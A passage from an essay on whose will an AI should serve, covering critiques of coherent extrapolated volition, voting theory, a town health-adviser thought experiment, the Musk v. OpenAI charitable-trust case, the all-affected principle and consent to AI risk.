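The check assumes that the AI begins with everyone alive. The Arbital entry defends this starting point as the least "jerky" choice and as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without discussion because it stands out. This starting point leaves out the dead and nonhuman animals. If most living people would care about animals on reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals. Animals given votes of their own might want something very strange.

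The entry's more practical reason for excluding animals is that they don't sponsor the project and can't withdraw their support. That argument would also exclude babies and uncontacted tribes, but the entry includes them because ignoring living people would be unkind and because they will be around in the future. So who is included depends partly on fairness and partly on who could cause trouble.

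A reader commenting on the entry questions these two reasons separately. Under equal votes for the living, rich people would lose some of their current influence. Someone else might want votes for everyone who has ever lived, and a woman with many children might want votes for future generations. The commenter thinks that none of these options stands out enough to end the argument. If the aim is to avoid conflict, it would seem more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal votes instead sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best able to build something else.

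One answer is that a superintelligent AI would create so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over it. The commenter accepts this for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what the rest of the world is like, and more wealth won't create a future that satisfies both a vegan and a cattle farmer.

The town already has this problem, since its 400 opponents could leave and take $88,000 with them. That is a practical reason to bargain with them, but it doesn't show that their informed wishes deserve more weight.

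### Bargaining with people who want to cause harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model in which competing moral theories bargain as if in a parliament, and some versions of CEV would have people's extrapolated wishes bargain in the same way. This raises a further difficulty, because the outcome depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's model, if the parties reach no deal, each has a chance of being picked at random as dictator.

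Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else and the other 99% would create a heaven. Let heaven be worth 1, an empty universe 0 and hell −100. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty universe. The majority would therefore give up everything to keep the talks from failing, and the 1% could demand the entire future.

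In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the random-dictator starting point. He added that anyone who might miss such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not smart enough to implement CEV.

Better information wouldn't change what the 1% want, because they aren't mistaken about anything. Some people who want to hurt others might stop wanting to if they understood themselves better, but CEV's safety can't depend on all of them changing.

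### Consulting only the wise

If humanity might contain so many selfish or cruel people, one alternative is to extrapolate only a better group. In 2011, the LessWrong user Phlebas argued for using a small, distinguished group, with Nobel Prize winners (excluding the Peace Prize) as the main example. Programmers might find it too difficult to scan and extrapolate billions of minds. A small group with similar outlooks would produce a clearer answer, and if the programmers could extrapolate it more accurately, the result might reflect humanity's wishes better than a poor extrapolation of everyone.

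Other users doubted this, arguing that prizes reward scientific ability and CEV already asks what people would want if they were smarter, so laureates' intelligence is no great advantage. Nobody had shown that laureates were kinder than other people. If the problem is the number of minds, a lottery would solve it without favouring anyone. The user wedrifid added that if consulting a small group were the best way to serve everyone, a competent AI could work that out for itself.

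Yudkowsky had given another reply in 2004, arguing that if the wisest people aren't wise enough, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and then it could just as well extrapolate everyone. He added that programmers who choose their own definition of wisdom are "taking over the world by proxy".

Some participants in cousin_it's discussion preferred a different small group, the people who pay for or work on the project. One trusted the institute's supporters to be well-meaning but was less sure about humanity. Another, DanArmak, expected most people to find CEV an acceptable compromise, better than the present but far worse than getting their own way. He therefore expected any group that built such an AI to prefer its own collective volition. Others replied that governments and donors would be much more hostile to a project that served only its founders. That may be true, but it is an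 argument about whether the founders could carry out the project, and it would lose its force if they could work in secret.

### Hibbard and Goertzel

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) made an early political objection in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complaining that Yudkowsky told people to ignore the politics of AI. He argued that if the institute's AI found no common will and stood down, nothing would stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. If the institute succeeded, he thought the US government would probably take over its work. He cited as a precedent George Davida, a professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and found that the government wanted to suppress it.

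Hibbard also doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would converge, since any prediction covers many possible futures and one collective will may not fit them all. He thought predicting the future was part of intelligence and didn't need a special theory. He proposed instead that an AI learn what makes people happy over the long term, giving extra weight to unhappiness, while it continued to interact with them.

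Yudkowsky intended CEV as a first step that humanity could replace, so Hibbard was partly unfair to accuse him of wanting to calculate a "final" volition in advance. But Hibbard's plan has the AI keep learning from people as they react, while Yudkowsky's has it try to predict their reactions beforehand.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already clashed over democracy. In *SIAI critique*, a collection of his exchanges with the institute, Hibbard accused it of contempt for the democratic process. Yudkowsky (2003) had written that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. Ignorance is a fair complaint about legislatures, but voters can remove a legislator they dislike, which they can't do with a prediction about themselves.

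Goertzel's alternative begins with what people actually choose, so Fred's volition is to marry Susie and to kill Steve. *Coherent Aggregated Volition* describes a search for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people hold now, and evidence for its beliefs. For the town's adviser, the search would drop the belief that false alarms are rare if the evidence was against it, and otherwise stay close to what the contributors think.

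The main attraction is staying close to people's existing views. When Goertzel used a reasoning program to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs one belief at a time, it sometimes produced a set far from the original even when a consistent one was nearby. An AI that improved people's views step by step might also end up far from the views they started with.

The method still leaves many choices to whoever runs it, such as how to average people's views and how much evidence should count against popularity. Goertzel thought that CEV would involve just as many choices if anyone specified it precisely. Depending on those choices, Fred might or might not "really" want to marry Susie. Goertzel later renamed the idea "coherent blended volition" because readers had confused aggregating people's values with averaging them, according to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*.

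Goertzel admits that a summary of humanity as it is will include more of humanity's bad side. If most of the town despises the farm workers, the summary will include that contempt, except for whatever the evidence can correct. In return, people get to outgrow their faults themselves. Goertzel thinks that part of being Fred is realising for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way.

### Is a better-informed self a good judge?

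In philosophy, *ideal-advisor* theories hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of you would want for you. CEV applies this idea to everyone at once. The idea is appealing because people often regret choices they made in ignorance.

The philosopher David Sobel objects that the improved version of you, as your adviser, may see your ordinary life the way you would see a terrible disability, and might even conclude that you would be better off dead. A reader of the Arbital entry suggests limiting the improvements to knowledge and skills that you could acquire yourself, given enough time and resources. Your adviser would then see you as misinformed but not hopeless.

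There may also be no single improved version of Fred. If he studies medicine before he falls in love, he may end up with different values than if he studies it afterwards. Goertzel notes that Fred could become many different people, and that averaging them requires choosing how to average. The present Fred might not recognise any of them as himself.

Errors in the extrapolation could be hard to detect. A participant in cousin_it's discussion imagined an AI announcing that everyone would, on reflection, want to wear watermelons on their feet. This could be a profound discovery or a bug in the code. People's surprise wouldn't show which, because extrapolation is meant to find wishes they don't yet have. A Last Judge could refuse anything that looked mad, but Yudkowsky warned that even a good future would contain things that horrify us, as the year 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800.

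### Informing real people

If the only improvements that matter are ones people could make themselves, a town can try to make them. Suppose the contributors choose 40 of themselves by lot to spend three weekends on the alert rule. They hear from the night nurse, a woman whose brother's call for help went unnoticed, and another whose husband reads her messages. They see how many false alarms occurred in a trial. At the end, 28 of the 40 want to replace the rule with one that lets each user choose a contact in advance.

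This covers part of what Yudkowsky wanted. The 40 know more than they did, and they have thought about the question together. They haven't become faster thinkers or better people, and they may have been swayed by whoever spoke most confidently. But they can explain their reasons and answer questions about them. If anyone claims that a member would support the new rule once she understood it, she can reply that she understands it and still opposes it.

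The other 960 contributors weren't there. If the organisers adopt the new rule because they think those contributors *would* have agreed had they attended, they are extrapolating again, this time from a sample of 40 people. Their guess may be good, and better than one from a single organiser or an AI summary. But for the contributors to make their own informed decision, the organisers need to give the 960 the same evidence and let them vote.

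Goertzel thought it would "surely be a good idea" to help people reflect on their goals and beliefs before combining them. Yudkowsky also expected humanity to move to direct voting once people were wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. In both cases, informed people speak for themselves. Extrapolation substitutes for this when people can't be asked or can't learn enough in time, as with an unconscious patient or, in Yudkowsky's view, a species that urgently needs help to survive. The town has three free weekends and can hold a vote, so it has little reason to guess what its residents would want.

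## Binding members who disagree

Even a well-informed vote on the alert rule could end 600 to 400. The fourth premise is that the group's will has authority over the 400 who voted against it. Suppose one of them, Dana, gave $20 and thinks alerts will scare people away from asking for help. The result might require her to let the organisers run the rule without sabotaging it. It might also require her to leave her money in the project, or to accept alerts about her own messages when she uses the adviser. Each requirement is more demanding than the one before, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the next.

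### Agreeing to the vote beforehand

The most natural argument for binding Dana is that she agreed to it by joining a group that settles things by voting. If she had won, she would have expected the 600 to accept the result.

Her best reply is that she didn't agree to have this question decided by vote. Whether she is right depends on what she was told on the funding page. If she was told that members would vote on how the adviser works, her agreement covers alerts to relatives, even though nobody had thought of them yet. People often accept open-ended procedures because they want some way to deal with whatever comes up, as when they buy a flat in a building with a residents' association. If the page mentioned only votes on the adviser's name and opening hours, the 600 can't treat her agreement as covering alerts to relatives.

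For a vote to bind a member who disagrees, she must also have agreed to how votes are counted. A large donor who read only that "members will vote" can fairly say that he never accepted one vote per person.

Even if the page is clear, Dana's agreement to it doesn't easily cover alerts about herself. Letting others choose a product's features is very different from letting the product contact her brother. Her agreement gives her a good reason not to interfere with the organisers, and probably to leave her money in, but a much weaker reason to accept the alerts.

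### What the 600 can complain about

If the contributors have a joint commitment in Margaret Gilbert's sense, the others can rebuke Dana for posting instructions for fooling the detector.

But Gilbert doesn't claim that such a commitment is a moral duty, and a justified complaint doesn't always show that someone acted wrongly. Suppose three burglars plan a robbery and one backs out on the night. The other two can call him a traitor, and he did commit himself, but he was right to back out. So if Dana has good evidence that alerts are getting users hurt, the commitment means she owes the others an explanation, but it doesn't show that she must keep quiet.

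### Equal votes and May's theorem

Another argument is that majority rule treats the members it outvotes with respect. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that it gives each person's view, including the views of those who lose the vote, as much weight as possible without giving anyone else's less.

The mathematician Kenneth May made part of this idea precise in 1952. Suppose a group must choose between two options, and each member prefers one of them or is indifferent. May proved that simple majority rule, under which the option with more supporters wins and equal numbers produce a tie, is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions:

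1. *Decisiveness*: for every possible set of votes, the rule gives exactly one result, which is a win for one option or a tie.
2. *Anonymity*: if two members swap votes, the result stays the same.
3. *Neutrality*: if every member's preference is reversed, the result is reversed too.
4. *Positive responsiveness*: if an option is winning or tied, and at least one member shifts towards it while nobody shifts away, it wins.

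Counting dollars violates anonymity, because the result can change when a large giver and a small giver swap votes. Requiring a two-thirds majority for alerts violates neutrality, because "no alerts" could win with only 400 votes and alerts couldn't. Declaring a tie unless one side has two thirds is neutral but violates positive responsiveness, because a 500–500 tie would remain a tie at 501–499.

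The theorem is a good reason to use majority voting if the town has to make one decision for everybody, but it doesn't show that one decision is necessary. If each user can have her own setting, the most respectful choice may be to let Dana switch alerts off. Anonymity also means that votes count equally, regardless of how much each voter has at stake.

The town could also treat people equally without majority rule by drawing one ballot at random, which would give the 400 a 40% chance of winning. May's theorem doesn't cover this because it deals only with rules that don't involve chance. A lottery seems perverse for a single vote, but the 400 might reasonably prefer it if they had lost every vote for ten years.

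### How large a majority to require

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how large a majority a self-interested person would want a group to require if she did not yet know which side she would be on in future votes. They saw nothing special about a threshold of 50%.

Such a person faces two kinds of cost. *External costs* are those that other people's decisions impose on her. They fall as the required majority rises, and reach zero under unanimity, when she can veto anything. *Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required majority, and rise very steeply near unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand a high price for a vote. If *k* is the number of people who must agree, she wants the *k* that minimises

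external costs(*k*) + decision costs(*k*).

At that point, requiring one more vote would add as much to decision costs as it would save in external costs.

The best majority therefore depends on the decision. Suppose the town has two proposals. One turns alerts on by default, but any user can turn them off and members can vote again in six months. The other trains the adviser's model on members' past conversations and publishes it for other towns to download. Once strangers have copies, no later vote can take them back. With invented costs in dollars per member, the calculation might look like this:

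| Required majority | Decision costs | External costs, default | Total, default | External costs, training | Total, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 5 | 8 | **13** | 60 | 65 |
| Two thirds | 9 | 5 | 14 | 40 | 49 |
| Four fifths | 20 | 3 | 23 | 20 | **40** |
| Everyone | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

A simple majority is the least burdensome voting rule for the default, and four fifths is the least burdensome for the training decision. If each proposal got 600 votes, the default would pass and the training would not.

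One objection is that Dana can also lose when a measure she *wants* fails. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that if a person is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, and minds both kinds of defeat equally, simple majority rule gives her the best chance of getting her way. The objection is strong for the default, where a wrong "no" lasts as long as a wrong "yes". It is weaker for the training decision, because members who refuse to publish the model this year can still publish it next year, but they can't undo publication.

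This argument doesn't involve a group will. Buchanan and Tullock explained collective choice entirely in terms of individuals, and they wanted everyone to agree on the voting rules at the start. If Dana's fellow members rely on this argument, they are again arguing that she consented, or making the weaker claim that she would have if she had thought about it.

### Leaving the group

Dana could also leave, and if she stays, the others may take that as acceptance. This works well for a walking club, which she can leave without losing anything, but less well once the money is gone.

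Suppose the organisers have spent $60,000 of the $100,000 and offer leavers their share of the rest. Dana would get back $8, and a large giver would get $328. If all 400 opponents left, they would take $35,200, leaving the 600 supporters with $4,800 to run an adviser for the whole town. A right to leave with a refund can therefore destroy the project, and it lets the richer side threaten to leave in every later argument. Without refunds, Dana can still leave but will have helped pay for the result of the vote.

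She also needs an alternative to the adviser. If the clinic uses it for all its patients, giving up her membership won't free her from the alert rule, and she will lose her vote on changing it. Staying is then much like staying aboard Hume's ship. The organisers could make her freedom to leave more meaningful by holding the vote before spending the money, or by letting the 400 run a copy of the adviser without alerts.

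### An experiment on losing

Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for people's willingness to accept as legitimate a decision that went against them. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could increase it.

The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and aimed for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Everyone voted on three proposals: a $30 federal minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestically. For each proposal, the researchers then showed every participant a simulated decision that went against that participant's stated preference.

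The experiment varied two things independently, which produced four groups of 42 to 48 people. About half the participants first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions, and about half saw a display of the interviewees before learning the result. The display showed each interviewee as a figure, positioned by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants had to open three profiles with different views, where they could read and hear interview excerpts. On average they opened about four and listened to six minutes of audio.

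Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about the process and one another, mostly on seven-point scales. The table shows the main effects of the display among people who hadn't had the interview. Effects are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers varied.

| What participants reported | Effect of the display | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
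| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Sense that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policies, before and after | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

The display had a large effect on trust but barely changed anyone's mind about the policies. Its effect on willingness to abide, which matters most for the 400, was about half its effect on trust and could more easily be due to chance. The interview alone made people feel more heard by 0.51 standard deviations but had no clear effect on most other measures.

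The interview also seemed to weaken the display's effect on trust, from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewed people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, the display might have less effect on Dana, who helped pay for the adviser, than on someone who had only ticked a box.

The study can't show which part of the display mattered: the voices, the life stories or the spread of opinion. It also had no winners to compare with the losers, and participants only said whether they *would* abide by decisions that didn't affect their lives. Follow-up interviews with 22 people suggest that a count alone often isn't enough. One participant complained that "because the majority of people supported this" wasn't a reason, since it left out whether the policy was good for business.

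### Accepting a decision and owing it obedience

Some participants trusted the outcome more, but the researchers had fixed it. They selected profiles whose average predicted support matched the decision, so supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. One participant told the interviewers that they had suspected the percentages weren't real, but that hearing their own recording had reassured them that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had chosen which ones to show.

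This was a reasonable way to study losing, but it means the rise in trust can't be evidence that the losers had a duty to comply. People can accept a decision they have no duty to follow, and they can also reject one they should follow, like a tenant who signed a fair lease and resents paying the rent.

If the town's organisers play Dana recordings of neighbours who wanted alerts, and she stops complaining, they have made the town more peaceful and perhaps kinder. But this strengthens their case for binding her only if the recordings also gave her reasons or showed that the vote was fair. She may also have some duty to comply with the rule even while she campaigns against it. Another participant said much the same about a lost vote, which she had to honour but could still protest and write letters about.

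If the vote was fair and within its agreed scope, the 600 can reasonably ask Dana not to sabotage the adviser, and they can usually keep her $20. Alerts about her messages require either her permission or a reason strong enough to override her privacy, and the size of the majority is not such a reason.

### What the organisers owe the contributors

A shared purpose binds the people who run the project more clearly than it binds Dana. They asked for money for health advice, so they can't spend it on a boat, even if they all vote to. Charity law makes this duty enforceable in court.

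Elon Musk's lawsuit over his early gifts to OpenAI depended on that law. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*) lists three requirements for a charitable trust in California: the giver must show an intention to create one, there must be property to put in it, and its purpose must be charitable. A charity's founding documents also limit what it can do. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) cited a 1953 California decision that treats everything a purely charitable corporation owns as held in trust for the purposes in its articles. A donor can add a narrower restriction, such as requiring that a gift fund one professorship.

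The law protects a charity's stated purpose even against its donors' current wishes. If all 1,000 contributors had given to a health charity and later preferred a swimming pool, they couldn't simply vote to build one with the money. If the original purpose became impossible, a court could redirect the money to a similar purpose. A charity's purpose is quite unlike a continuing collective will, because it stays in force even when everyone who expressed it has changed their mind.

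Donors have traditionally had little power to enforce a charity's obligations. The state attorney general mainly does that, partly to protect charities from harassment by anyone with a grievance. In 1964 the California Supreme Court allowed suits by trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charity. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue over its gift for a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. Under the gift's terms, the money would go to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the conditions. One of the main disputes in Musk's case was whether a donor without such a clause can sue.

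### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founding certificate said its technology would benefit the public and that it would seek to make it open source "when applicable". According to the January 2026 ruling, Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. OpenAI reported in its filing that charitable contributions over those years totaled about $133 million, so most of the money came from others.

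By 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they would need far more money than donors would give. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the others seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate. That September, Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with it as a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November, Brockman wrote privately that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social mission. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees there.

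Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that he had made his gifts on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and stay a nonprofit, and that its leaders had broken both. He wanted OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Michigan Public, 2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business.

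OpenAI answered that the gifts were for its general purposes, and that Musk could point to no restriction beyond the mission in its public documents. It also argued that he had given up any legal interest in the money by paying it to intermediaries. These were a sponsoring charity and donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a gift and let the donor only advise on where it goes. OpenAI also said that California leaves such claims to the attorney general, who had refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, and that Musk had waited too long.

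The lack of a written agreement hurt Musk early on. When the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she noted that there was no contract or gift document, only emails, and called the merits a "toss-up", according to Courthouse News. In January 2026 she let the case go to trial, holding that a donor could sue, even one who had given through intermediaries. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes her reasoning that the opposite rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026).

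On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, explain that he had known about the conduct he was suing over before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, because under the verdict form it had to stop if it found the claims late.

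Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a review of the case through August 2026, reports that he had asked for an early final judgment so that he could. The judge hadn't yet granted it, and Musk hadn't filed a notice of appeal. Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

OpenAI's win is therefore weak evidence that a charity is allowed to change course as OpenAI did. The ruling that a donor can sue comes from a single trial judge. The attorney general's office may have influenced the outcome more than Musk did. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI completed its 2025 restructuring after months of tense talks with that office, and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of the business.

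The town's contributors could avoid some of Musk's difficulties by putting their conditions in writing before they pay. They could require, for example, that any unspent money go to the clinic if the organisers sell the adviser to an insurer. That would give them a definite term to enforce, if they noticed a breach and acted in time. Such a condition wouldn't help Dana with the alerts, because the adviser serves the purpose of giving health advice whether or not it alerts relatives.

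## Binding people who never joined

The fifth premise is that the contributors' will also has authority over the 9,000 residents who contributed nothing. Unlike Dana, who voted on alerts and lost, these residents never had a vote.

The contributors have a good case for going ahead without asking anybody. They spent their own money, and the website adviser imposes nothing on residents who never open it. Some outsiders benefit for free, because a neighbour who gets good advice about her flu stays home and doesn't pass it on. If all 10,000 residents had needed to agree, a single pharmacist worried about losing customers could have stopped the project. Few people would open a bakery or found a church under such a rule.

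But this shows only that the contributors may *build* the adviser. Once the clinic makes it part of ordinary care, the alert rule applies to patients who had no part in it, and the contributors need a further argument for binding those patients. On Kant's view, the contributors' will is still private in relation to them, however many contributors there are.

### Do people who benefit owe something in return?

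The contributors might say that outsiders who benefit from the adviser should accept its rules. This resembles what is now called the principle of fair play, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955. Under this principle, people who restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited.

Robert Nozick answered with an example in which 364 of your neighbours set up a public-address system, and each spends one day a year running the broadcasts. You have enjoyed listening, and now your day has come. Nozick thought you have no duty to give up that day, because no person or group may hand out benefits and then demand something in return.

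The political theorist George Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, replied that Nozick's examples work because the goods in them are trivial. Some goods, such as physical security and protection from a hostile environment, are necessary for an acceptable life whatever else a person wants. Klosko argued that if nobody can be kept from enjoying such a good, those who receive it owe a share of the effort, provided that the good is worth that effort to them and the scheme is fair. In a town with malaria, a man who refuses to drain the pond in his garden while his neighbours drain theirs seems to be treating them unfairly, even if he never asked them to start.

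Klosko treats goods differently when the providers can keep people from using them. If four people dig a well, a fifth owes them her labour only if she chooses to drink from it. The adviser is mostly like the well, since the clinic can offer it to patients who want it and treat the others as before. A patient may owe a fee for the adviser, but only if she uses it.

Suppose, though, that the adviser also detected disease outbreaks early enough to protect the whole town. Everyone would need that protection and nobody could be excluded from it, so the contributors could fairly ask the 9,000 outsiders to help pay. The outsiders still wouldn't have to accept alerts to their relatives. Some critics of fair play hold that people who owe a return may choose its form. Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, argues that fairness can settle exactly what people must do when a scheme supplies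 indispensable public goods. Even if he is right, the adviser would detect outbreaks just as well without messaging relatives, so fairness gives the outsiders a reason to help pay for detection but not to accept the messages.

### Being affected and being subjected

Fair play concerns what outsiders owe the group. Democratic theorists have also asked when the group owes outsiders a say in its decisions.

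Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's law code that what touches all alike needs the approval of all. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle a well-known modern form, noticed that it might entitle Latin Americans to vote in US elections.

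The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts consequences of that kind. He argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. The word "possibly" matters because the people a decision actually affects depend on how it turns out. The relatives plainly have a stake in the vote on the alert rule, but if the contributors reject it, no relative ever gets an alert, and the relatives then seem to have had no stake. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* concludes that Goodin's broad reading is the only coherent one, but that it can't serve the principle's intended purpose of determining who belongs to a particular group of voters.

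The principle can also take votes away. Fung and Gray describe an argument by the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein that people unaffected by a decision shouldn't influence it. If some of the town's large donors have private doctors and will never use the adviser, they would lose their votes on alerts, even though they paid for most of the adviser.

The *all-subjected principle* is narrower, since it gives a say only to people under a group's power. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) defends a version that applies to state coercion. He argues that coercion needs justification because it puts one person under another's will, even if it leaves her with plenty of good options. To justify it democratically, a state must let the people it coerces take part in deciding how it uses its power, not just give them good reasons. Even this narrower principle can therefore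 include non-members. Abizadeh concludes that foreigners should have a say in a country's border controls, because the guards use force on them too.

The tests give different results for different kinds of AI system:

| System | Who has a say if being affected is enough | Who has a say if only subjection counts |
|---|---|---|
| An app that residents may download | Users, relatives who get alerts, perhaps the pharmacist who loses customers | Nobody outside the group, since anyone can ignore the app |
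| A clinic's standard system | Patients, relatives and staff | Patients who can't get care without it, and staff who must follow it |
| An AI able to affect everyone | Everyone in the world | Everyone whom the AI, or the people controlling it, can force to obey |

The all-affected test seems too broad for the app, because the pharmacist had no right to keep his customers and the app can ask relatives for their permission.

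For the clinic, the two tests largely agree about patients. Abizadeh writes about states, so applying his argument to a clinic stretches it, but not far if the clinic is public and the only one in town. In the third case, the narrower test would count everyone as subjected if an AI gave them orders, but might not if it accidentally killed them without ever giving one. The people killed surely had as strong a claim to be heard beforehand. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected, which would close this gap.

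The political philosopher Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, doubts that being affected by a decision is a good reason to give someone a vote on it. People govern themselves when a group with shared priorities makes its own decisions, and outsiders who don't share those priorities can undermine this self-government. A vote also does little to protect a small minority, because they will be outvoted. The contributors could use both points to justify excluding the 9,000. But Stilz thinks people's important interests deserve protection whether or not they have a vote, so her argument wouldn't let the contributors do whatever they like to patients.

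The philosopher Laura Valentini lived in Britain without citizenship during the Brexit referendum. She concludes that she was entitled to some influence because she had helped sustain the country's institutions, not merely because the result affected her. The contributors base their own authority on having contributed, so her reasoning is hard for them to reject. If local taxes pay for the clinic, most of the 9,000 have contributed too, to the place where the adviser will work.

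### Risks that nobody agreed to take

A system can put outsiders at risk even if it never harms them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked few or none of the world's eight billion people before risking their lives with more advanced AI.

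A rule that nobody may endanger others without their consent would forbid ordinary activities. Anyone who drives to work puts pedestrians at some risk and could not get permission from all of them. Häggström points out that even crossing a street carries a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes the resulting dilemma for large projects. If each person has a veto, nobody can carry out a project that affects many people. If they don't, individuals can't opt out, so calling the arrangement informed consent is misleading.

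Setting a maximum acceptable risk avoids the veto, but someone has to choose the limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström objects to applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, 35 releases would carry a combined risk of about 51% (1 − 0.98³⁵). There is also no obvious reason Aaronson's 2% should bind someone who would accept only 0.01%.

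Hansson has suggested elsewhere that people may expose someone to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test, since most people both cause the danger and benefit from the roads. The town's adviser may pass too, if the patients who might get wrong answers are also the ones who benefit from the right ones. A company that endangers everyone and keeps most of the profit would be less likely to pass.

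*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five of the 24. Many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Other dangerous industries have mandatory standards and legal liability, but for AI these are new or missing, which leaves the people at risk with little recourse.

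Häggström accepts that medical-style consent won't work for a whole society and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That standard seems reasonable for one country, but it doesn't cover a Brazilian whom an American company puts at risk, because she can't vote in American elections.

### The unilateralist's curse

Risk also grows with the number of groups that can act. Suppose ten towns have each trained an adviser on patients' messages, and each is deciding whether to publish its model for anyone to use. Publishing would do more harm than good, because strangers could extract the messages. Each town has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it would be beneficial. The chance that at least one town goes ahead is

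1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. In its model, each group estimates a project's value with a random error and acts if its estimate is positive. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), a single group has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, while four groups have about a 50% chance that at least one of them does. No group in the model is selfish or biased, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody, as when the grazier Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859.

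The 65% figure holds only if the towns make their mistakes independently. If all ten hired the same consultant, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The groups can share their evidence, though they may not know about one another or may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous. A group can also correct for the curse on its own, by acting only when its estimate of the action's value is well above zero. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two groups and 1 for four. This needs no communication, but it requires a good guess about how many other groups there are and more careful reasoning than people usually manage.

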